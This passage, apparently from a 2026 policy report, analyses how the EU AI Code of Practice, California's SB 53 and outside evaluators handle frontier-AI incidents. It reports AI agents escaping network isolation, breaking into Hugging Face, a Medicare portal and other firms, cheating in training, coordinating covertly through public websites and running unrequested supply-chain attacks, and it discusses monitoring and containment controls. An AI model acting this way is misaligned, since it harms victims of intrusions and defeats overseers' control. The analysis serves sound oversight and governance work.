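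These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a mistake in OpenAI's network configuration let a research model in training get round network isolation and gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

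Under the August rules, an agent might continue for an hour before anyone used the 35-second control, because an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and staff could have another 30 minutes to investigate. The proposed training guidelines described below would pause some runs automatically, which should shorten the delay.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access. It now relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it has less evidence that the model is well behaved. Once employees or customers use the model, OpenAI places more weight on alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and system controls. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. This is better than testing the systems once, because a newer model may escape a system that contained its predecessor.

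### Cases at Anthropic and in OpenAI's internal use

Anthropic had similar failures. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes Anthropic's July announcement that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) attributes these breaches to misconfigured tests, so the organisational failure was in how people set up and checked the tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September.

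Anthropic also delayed preliminary training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the company as saying it made this decision independently of any security incidents. The delay is therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic responded to its four cases.

Employees also use unreleased models for real work, so keeping models off the internet during tests would not solve the whole problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests before internal use had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Because few people had access,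 OpenAI could learn from the failures before many people depended on the model.

Reuters also reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication and had turned a German website into a message board. OpenAI officials had known about the German site for weeks without publicly disclosing it.

### Whether the rules already covered these cases

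The Code's text covers much of what went wrong. Its rule on acceptable risk applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, and the glossary's definition of "use" includes the company's own use. Signatories must also take account of the security risks of giving test teams a version of the model with few safeguards, and protect the tests accordingly, which closely fits the Hugging Face attack.

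Coverage is less certain for a model that the company will never release. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act's exclusion for models used only for research covers the model behind most of the attack. It could not easily argue this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The argument also becomes harder to defend once a research model affects another company, since the exclusion is presumably meant for research that stays in the laboratory.

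Another weakness of the Code is that it lets companies rely on lighter tests during development, and these may not be enough for a model that can already break into other companies' systems.

Companies' own frameworks were narrower than the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the Code and California's law, covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" internal deployment, where a model might evade oversight. It is unclear whether a test counts as internal deployment. The rule on safeguards during development in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not apply, because OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level by July. Critics had already faulted Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance for lacking binding provisions on internal use.

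METR's comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes them as aiming to keep the risks of both developing and deploying models acceptable. The industry therefore recognised the risks of development before 2026. The failures came more from thin requirements for the development stage and from how companies ran their tests than from a gap in the Code.

The attack shows one way the Code could become outdated. The Code measures an outside attacker by people, time and money, but the agents at OpenAI went from finding Hugging Face credentials to gaining wide access in about two days, with no human directing the attack. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A small group with such a model could then do what once took ten professionals several months. The Code requires companies to consider the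 current and expected abilities of their own models when they set a Security Goal, but they should also consider other developers' models.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that safety cases for AI models will be hard to make as rigorous, because new behaviour can emerge as models become more capable.

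*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment, whereas OpenAI's proposal focuses on an earlier stage, when the model may still be changing.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main technical recommendations. Developers would check their training tasks for flaws and penalise models that exploit them. They would also track how often a model recognises a test and set limits at which training must stop. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. Records of agents' actions would be tamper-proof. Serious alerts would go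 to an on-call employee and automatically pause the affected run.

Under other recommendations, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Reviewers could include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of training would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause.

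Under the Code, a company sends the AI Office its detailed justification for proceeding only around the time of release. A safety case would put the reasoning in writing before training continued, when the company could still change the training tasks or strengthen the sandbox. The individual veto would also be stronger than the usual arrangement, in which advisers recommend and an executive decides.

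It is less clear whether the proposal would have prevented the July attack. The attack happened during an evaluation, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. But OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. A careful review of that run might have revealed both problems before the cyber tests began. A rule that paused training only when nobody answered an alert would not have helped on 27 June, because staff answered and let the test continue.

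Everyone with a veto would also work for the company. A research leader under pressure to finish a model has a reason to accept a weak safety case. A head of safety who isn't responsible for the training schedule would be a better check, provided that person could use the veto without risking their job. Linking incidents to performance reviews could discourage people from reporting minor ones.

OpenAI has since proposed common standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. InfoCom reported on 1 December that, for the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI favours basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard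 to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without appearing to cross the level that triggers the requirement.

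## Model reports, monitoring after release and incident reporting

Around the time of release, a company sends the AI Office the justification as part of a document called the Model Report (Commitment 7). After release, companies must keep gathering evidence about the model (Measure 3.5) and report serious incidents (Commitment 9). Commitment 10 sets out what they must record and publish.

### What a Model Report contains and when it is due

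In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the core of the Model Report is the company's detailed case that the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also include:

- a description of the model and its uses, including any use in building or testing other models;
- a specification of how the company intends the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a conversation starts;
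- the results of the risk analysis, with a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do;
- the safeguards and security measures, with the limitations of the safeguards;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no outsider evaluated the model;
- an outline of how the company will develop the model over the next six months and how its successors may differ.

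A company must also report anything about the model that changes risks beyond the model itself. One example is a training method that makes it much easier to spread a training run across many sites. Another is written reasoning that people find harder to follow, which would weaken a safeguard that other developers also use.

The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. A company can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the case for proceeding and any wider changes in risk, but not the full test results. If a company released a model on Monday 2 November 2026, the full report could arrive on 23 November, and until then the AI Office would have the company's reasoning without much of the evidence needed to check it.

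A company must update the report when something materially undermines the report's case, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable or a near miss involving a similar model. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them, and then five business days to send the update to the AI Office. Those five days start only when the company has approved the update internally, so slow approval can delay the update without breaking the five-day rule.

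A company needs to update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

### What the public sees and what only the AI Office sees

A system card is a company's public account of a model's tests and safeguards. It may draw on the same evidence as the Model Report, but the company decides how much to include, and readers cannot compel it to disclose the rest. The Code does not require a system card, but a detailed one could serve as the public summary that Measure 10.2 sometimes requires.

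| Information | What the Code makes public, where a summary is necessary | What the AI Office can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A summary | The full text |
| Case for releasing the model | High-level results of the risk assessment | The detailed case, the safety margin and the conditions that would undermine it |
| Model evaluations | High-level results | All relevant results, the methods and sample outputs |
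| Safeguards | A high-level description | Each safeguard and its limitations |
| Future models | Nothing | An outline of the next six months |
| Serious incidents | Nothing | An initial report, follow-ups and a final report |
| Architecture and records of key decisions | Nothing | Full details, on request |

Companies must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after release, so the AI Office could examine a decision long after the model is no longer in use.

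California requires developers to publish more. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. Europeans may therefore learn more about a large American developer's tests from its California report than from anything the Code requires it to publish.

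The state law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds might have to send the AI Office a full Model Report while publishing only a short summary or nothing.

### Late and missing system cards

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, companies largely decided when to publish a system card, and several published late. OpenAI launched its deep research tool on 2 February 2025 and released the system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. It explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok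 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August.

These cases don't show how often cards are late, but they involve three leading developers. A delay of a few weeks matters because many people start using a model immediately. Until the card is published, outside researchers can't check the company's claims, and businesses choosing a model have to rely on the launch announcement. The California legislature found in SB 53 that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

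SB 53 makes both companies' explanations harder, but not impossible, to use. It exempts models that a company shares with others mainly to develop or evaluate them. A company could claim this exemption for a public preview, but the argument is weak if ordinary customers use the preview for their work. Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, and not on the company's opinion of how advanced it is. But each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report, so a company that defines minor updates broadly could still make a significant release without one.

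### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5, a company must monitor a model from its release until the company withdraws it from the market. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, talks with affected groups, and searches of public forums and known malware. If the company runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't see most of what people do with it, so the developer has to rely more on outside sources.

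Companies must also give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards;
- the written reasoning of both versions, where available.

A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a given risk is exempt. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, but it sets those criteria itself and decides how many evaluators are adequate. It may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. Such training would inflate later results.

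The company also may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering the public. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay has to be exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

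The company must use what it learns from monitoring to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Suppose a company approved a model on the assumption that it could not complete a network intrusion without expert help. Three months later, monitoring shows that amateurs are using the model with a popular new tool to break into networks. The company has to repeat the risk assessment with that tool included, strengthen its safeguards if necessary and update the report. It should also take the finding into account when forecasting when its models will reach the next risk tier.

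At the Signatory Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can use data on real use for this purpose. According to CADE's summary, the Office presented such data as a complement to tests before release. The Code already required monitoring throughout a model's time on the market, so the meeting seems to have clarified a method more than it created a duty, although Digital Magazin describes the presentation as turning a one-off check into continuous observation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests to companies for information, on 29 August, covered monitoring after release.

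Companies' public reports on misuse and usage give only part of this information. Gizmodo quotes an OpenAI misuse report in which the company says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". A report on the cases a company caught reveals little about the ones it missed. A company that bans 40 malicious groups has missed about 10 if its monitoring catches 80 per cent of such groups, but about 360 if it catches 10 per cent. The company could estimate its detection rate by having testers imitate malicious users and counting how many its staff detect.

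Reports on ordinary usage don't show how many people attempt something dangerous or how far they get, which a risk assessment needs. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, classifies conversations with Claude by the kind of work people do, which is useful for studying jobs. Usage data could supply the number of dangerous attempts, one of the weakest figures in most estimates of misuse. A company may have good reasons not to publish that number, but those reasons don't apply to a confidential report to the AI Office.

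### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets a reporting deadline for each of these and another for serious cybersecurity breaches.

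| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report to the AI Office under the Code | Report to the state under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | 15 days, if access to the parameters causes death or injury, or the harm is catastrophic |
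| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it follows from loss of control or access to the parameters, or the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, if a person is injured in one of those ways, or the harm is catastrophic |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls | No separate deadline | 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and no test was designed to elicit it |

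The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, according to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, though an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as running from the incident itself. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These reports are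 exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals every year.

The Californian definitions are much narrower than the Code's. A model could break into several companies and steal their data without the developer having to report it, as long as nobody died or was injured, the harm was not catastrophic and the model did not deceive its developer. Under the Code, the developer would have to report a serious breach of this kind within five days.

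Even under the Code, the duty to report a cybersecurity breach is open to dispute, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a company could argue that a break-in that caused no serious harm isn't a serious incident. This argument isn't very convincing, since it would leave the five-day deadline with little purpose, and signatories are asked to interpret the Code with the aim of reducing systemic risk. But a company that is in a hurry and worried about its reputation may well accept it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

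### Which incidents reached the Commission

Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on their models' intrusions before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A formal incident report must contain specific information, so a briefing may not qualify as one. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the company had filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had claimed that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

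Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of a German website as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who was discussing the site and confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report that case. The quote doesn't specify which incident the report covered, so the spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

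The researchers who found the activity counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. That much coordination is alarming, but it is hard to identify anyone it seriously harmed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the case doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories for security breaches or serious harm. Reporting rules based on harm can miss this kind of early warning. The Code partly makes up for this by asking companies to include data on near misses in their incident reports, but companies only write those reports when there is a serious incident.

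OpenAI admitted a similar gap in its own practice. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated misalignment mainly as a research question and described it in system cards. It said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing individual incidents as well.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It had first failed to get non-public data from another agency.

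OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, so both reporting periods would have started by then.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rules would have required, had they applied |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches non-public files | Nothing yet, because OpenAI does not know |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | Both clocks start |
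| 17 August | | Initial report to the AI Office, under the Code's five-day limit |
| 27 August | | Report to California, under the 15-day limit |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | |
| 14 September | | First update to the AI Office, if the case is still open |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | |

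OpenAI's email came 24 days after the European deadline and 14 days after the Californian one. The longest delay, 55 days, came before either reporting period would have started. A deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten that delay, and it gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report than a company that finds its problems quickly.

Neither law clearly applied to the breach. California's is easier to judge, because the breach fits none of the state's definitions of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got round the portal's restrictions, but no published evidence shows that it deceived OpenAI.

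Whether the Code applied depends partly on whether the breach was "serious". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to OpenAI, the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". However, the agent ran commands on a government server and created a test file there, and an attacker could have used the same flaw to do much more.

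OpenAI might also argue that the rules don't cover an internal agent. The duty to monitor a model after release would not have applied if the underlying model was not on the market. Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's life, so whether it covers the agent may depend on whether the agent ran on a version of a model that OpenAI sold in Europe. The attack may also fall outside the rules because the victim was in Australia, and the AI Act defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how widely the Act applies, while the AI Office investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks.

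A report that met both deadlines would still have gone to authorities in Brussels and Sacramento, not Australia. Neither the Code's incident measures nor SB 53 requires a company to notify the victim of an attack by its model, although other laws may. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". OpenAI sent the notification to an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the email. The prime minister's office heard about the attack nine days after the email was sent.

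OpenAI announced a framework for faster disclosure on 16 September. An Australian official, citing news reports, said it gives the company six business days to disclose incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have disclosed the breach by 28 August. But the framework's effect depends on OpenAI's own decisions about when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs.

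## Outside evaluators and regulators

Companies produce most of the evidence about their own models. They choose the tests, run them and report the incidents they notice. Independent evaluators can repeat or extend those tests, but usually only if the company gives them access. The AI Office has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026, but it has a small staff and is still developing the ability to test models itself.

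### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

Under Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter, a signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It does not need them for a risk if the model counts as about as safe as a reference model, or safer. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone suitable. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

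One practical reason for excusing a failed search for an outside evaluator is that few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and those that can may be busy when a company wants to launch. But the company sets the terms, and good evaluators may well refuse if it allows ten days, pays nothing and forbids publication. The company must explain in its Model Report why no outsider evaluated the model, so the AI Office can ask what terms it offered and when.

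Outside evaluators need the same things as the company's own testers, including enough time and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Their right to publish is less clear. The Code sets a 30-business-day limit on delaying publication, but that limit is part of its rules on research after release. Before release, who can publish what depends largely on the contract between the company and the evaluator.

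None of the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act mentions outside evaluators. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission derives this obligation from the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Whether the Act itself requires outside testing matters little for signatories of the code, which have already accepted the requirement. Meta has not signed, so it could argue that rigorous internal tests are enough, and the Commission would have to show why they aren't.

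### Who counts as qualified and independent

The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published its report on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

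The participants liked the proposal overall but raised concerns and asked for clarifications. They also suggested ways to score financial and management independence, which is probably the hardest part. An evaluation firm that earns €6 million of its €10 million revenue from one developer could lose most of its business by writing a harsh report, even if it never writes a dishonest one. A score based only on payments would not reflect the dependence of a charity that accepts no fees but may need early access to the developer's next model to continue its research.

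The Office chose the participating organisations partly for their experience evaluating models, so some of them may later receive scores under the system they helped to design. This is hard to avoid because so few people do this work. The Office describes the report as its current view and may change it.

### What outsiders examined in 2026

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on information OpenAI chose to share. The model's cheating had spoiled METR's own measurement, so METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. An evaluator with access only to the model would have had much less evidence.

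METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. It still does not have full control over what it publishes. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, the evaluators worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Companies can also limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI, for example, limited METR and Redwood Research to one week of the Hugging Face case.

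The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need fees from developers, but it has no legal power to demand a model. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. The attack was unrequested, and its targets were outside the model's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs.

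In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone after targets outside its assignment and Astra never had. Both results can be right, because the tests used different tasks. The institute also counted completed attacks, so Astra may have scored higher partly because it is better at completing them. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that Astra no longer strayed outside its assignment. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders design their own tests instead of checking the company's.

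The institute can do this only when a company cooperates. Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes. The company may have had a good reason, but voluntary testing is least reliable for the models that developers would rather not have tested.

Giving outside evaluators access to models also creates risks. At a meeting on 9 October, Virkkunen listed incidents in which developers and independent evaluation organisations had lost control of AI agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. An evaluator that runs a capable model without its safeguards needs containment as good as the developer's. The Code requires evaluators to have appropriate information security, which will exclude some small research groups that are otherwise well qualified.

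### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and the Paris call

Conventional evaluators get access to a nearly finished model for a few weeks. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could follow a model through training and internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a few days after the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

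An embedded evaluator could have helped at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to a cyber test and let the test continue. A conventional evaluator would not have been there. But to make a difference, an embedded evaluator would have needed permission to see the alert and someone outside the research team to tell. The value of the pledges therefore depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, what they can see, and whether they can take a concern to a regulator without the company's consent. Evaluators who spend years in one company may also come to share its assumptions, a problem bank supervisors have had to guard against when stationing examiners inside large banks.

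Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These public inspectors would answer to a regulator from the start, so it would be clear who should receive their findings. A permanent presence would probably need a new law, since the AI Act provides for evaluations of particular models.

Two joint declarations followed the pledges. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor of internal controls does a different job from a model evaluator, and might confirm that a company followed its cyber-testing procedure without discovering that the tests were too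 easy.

France announced the Paris call on 9 November. According to Libnanews (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. The call also supports independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, with a public directory for non-sensitive results. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The UK plans to press for international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

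| Promise | Who made it | What it adds | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Continuing outside access to the company's work | No set penalty |
| White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor and a board committee | No penalty; the accord is voluntary |
| Paris call | Seven companies, with several governments | Disclosure of known risks and a public directory of results | No penalties or timetable in the French announcement |
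| The Code | Its signatories | Outside evaluation for each systemic risk, with exceptions | The Commission can enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act |

Only the last row is backed by a regulator. The others may still influence behaviour, since a company that has publicly promised an auditor will find it awkward not to appoint one. The Paris directory could also be useful if companies have to include unfavourable results, but if they can choose which results to submit, it would mostly show their successes.

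### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Until August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill to see their most advanced models, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted when OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had been less forthcoming with Mythos and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman responded that the Commission would ensure it got access if needed once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

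Those powers have applied since 2 August 2026. They come from four articles of the AI Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | To assess whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through appointed experts, with access to the model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
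| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | If a breach is intentional or negligent |

The fixed sum matters for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3 per cent of their turnover is less than €15 million. The maximum fine is 15 per cent of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million, and €1.2 billion for one with €40 billion. The Commission has imposed fines on roughly this scale under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

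An order to withdraw a model could cost a large developer more than a fine, because the developer would lose European sales while competitors kept theirs. The European Commission would need solid evidence before ordering a withdrawal. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission publication, describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

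### The first requests for information

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month. The first requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend.

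One set of requests asked about safety and security, including independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other concerned copyright and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright set alone, while Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the same number for both sets combined. Some companies may have received both, so the figure doesn't show how many developers had to answer questions about systemic risk.

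Accounts also differ on whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In parts of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request and is liable only if it gives a misleading answer. Mondaq describes that rule for certain AI systems under the Office's supervision. But for general-purpose models, it lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine under Article 101, so the word "simple" is a poor reason for a model developer not to answer.

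ECO reports Virkkunen as saying on 9 November that the large developers had replied and that the Office was analysing their responses. She also said that the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday, 6 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to cover every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

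The Office probably asked about general practices first and about the incidents in detail only in November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Press reports in October described earlier requests about the summer's attacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office sent those requests because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin that month (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August requests.

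It is unclear how far the Act applies during testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not cover a model until the developer places it on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but says they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading would let the Office act on the Hugging Face attack, but a developer with poor containment would face no enforcement until the containment failed. The Code is stricter because it also covers development.

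By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In November Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said investigations could follow.

She added that several American states were also investigating, but ECO did not report which states or under which laws. A state can investigate under its general consumer protection law rather than a law on frontier models, so her remark does not show that California has begun to enforce SB 53. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

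### Staff, scientists and contractors

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

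Forty people can read Model Reports and ask good questions, but they would struggle to run several month-long evaluations at once. The Office has therefore brought in outside help, appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. It is also building its own secure test environments so it can examine the most advanced models without relying solely on developers' reports.

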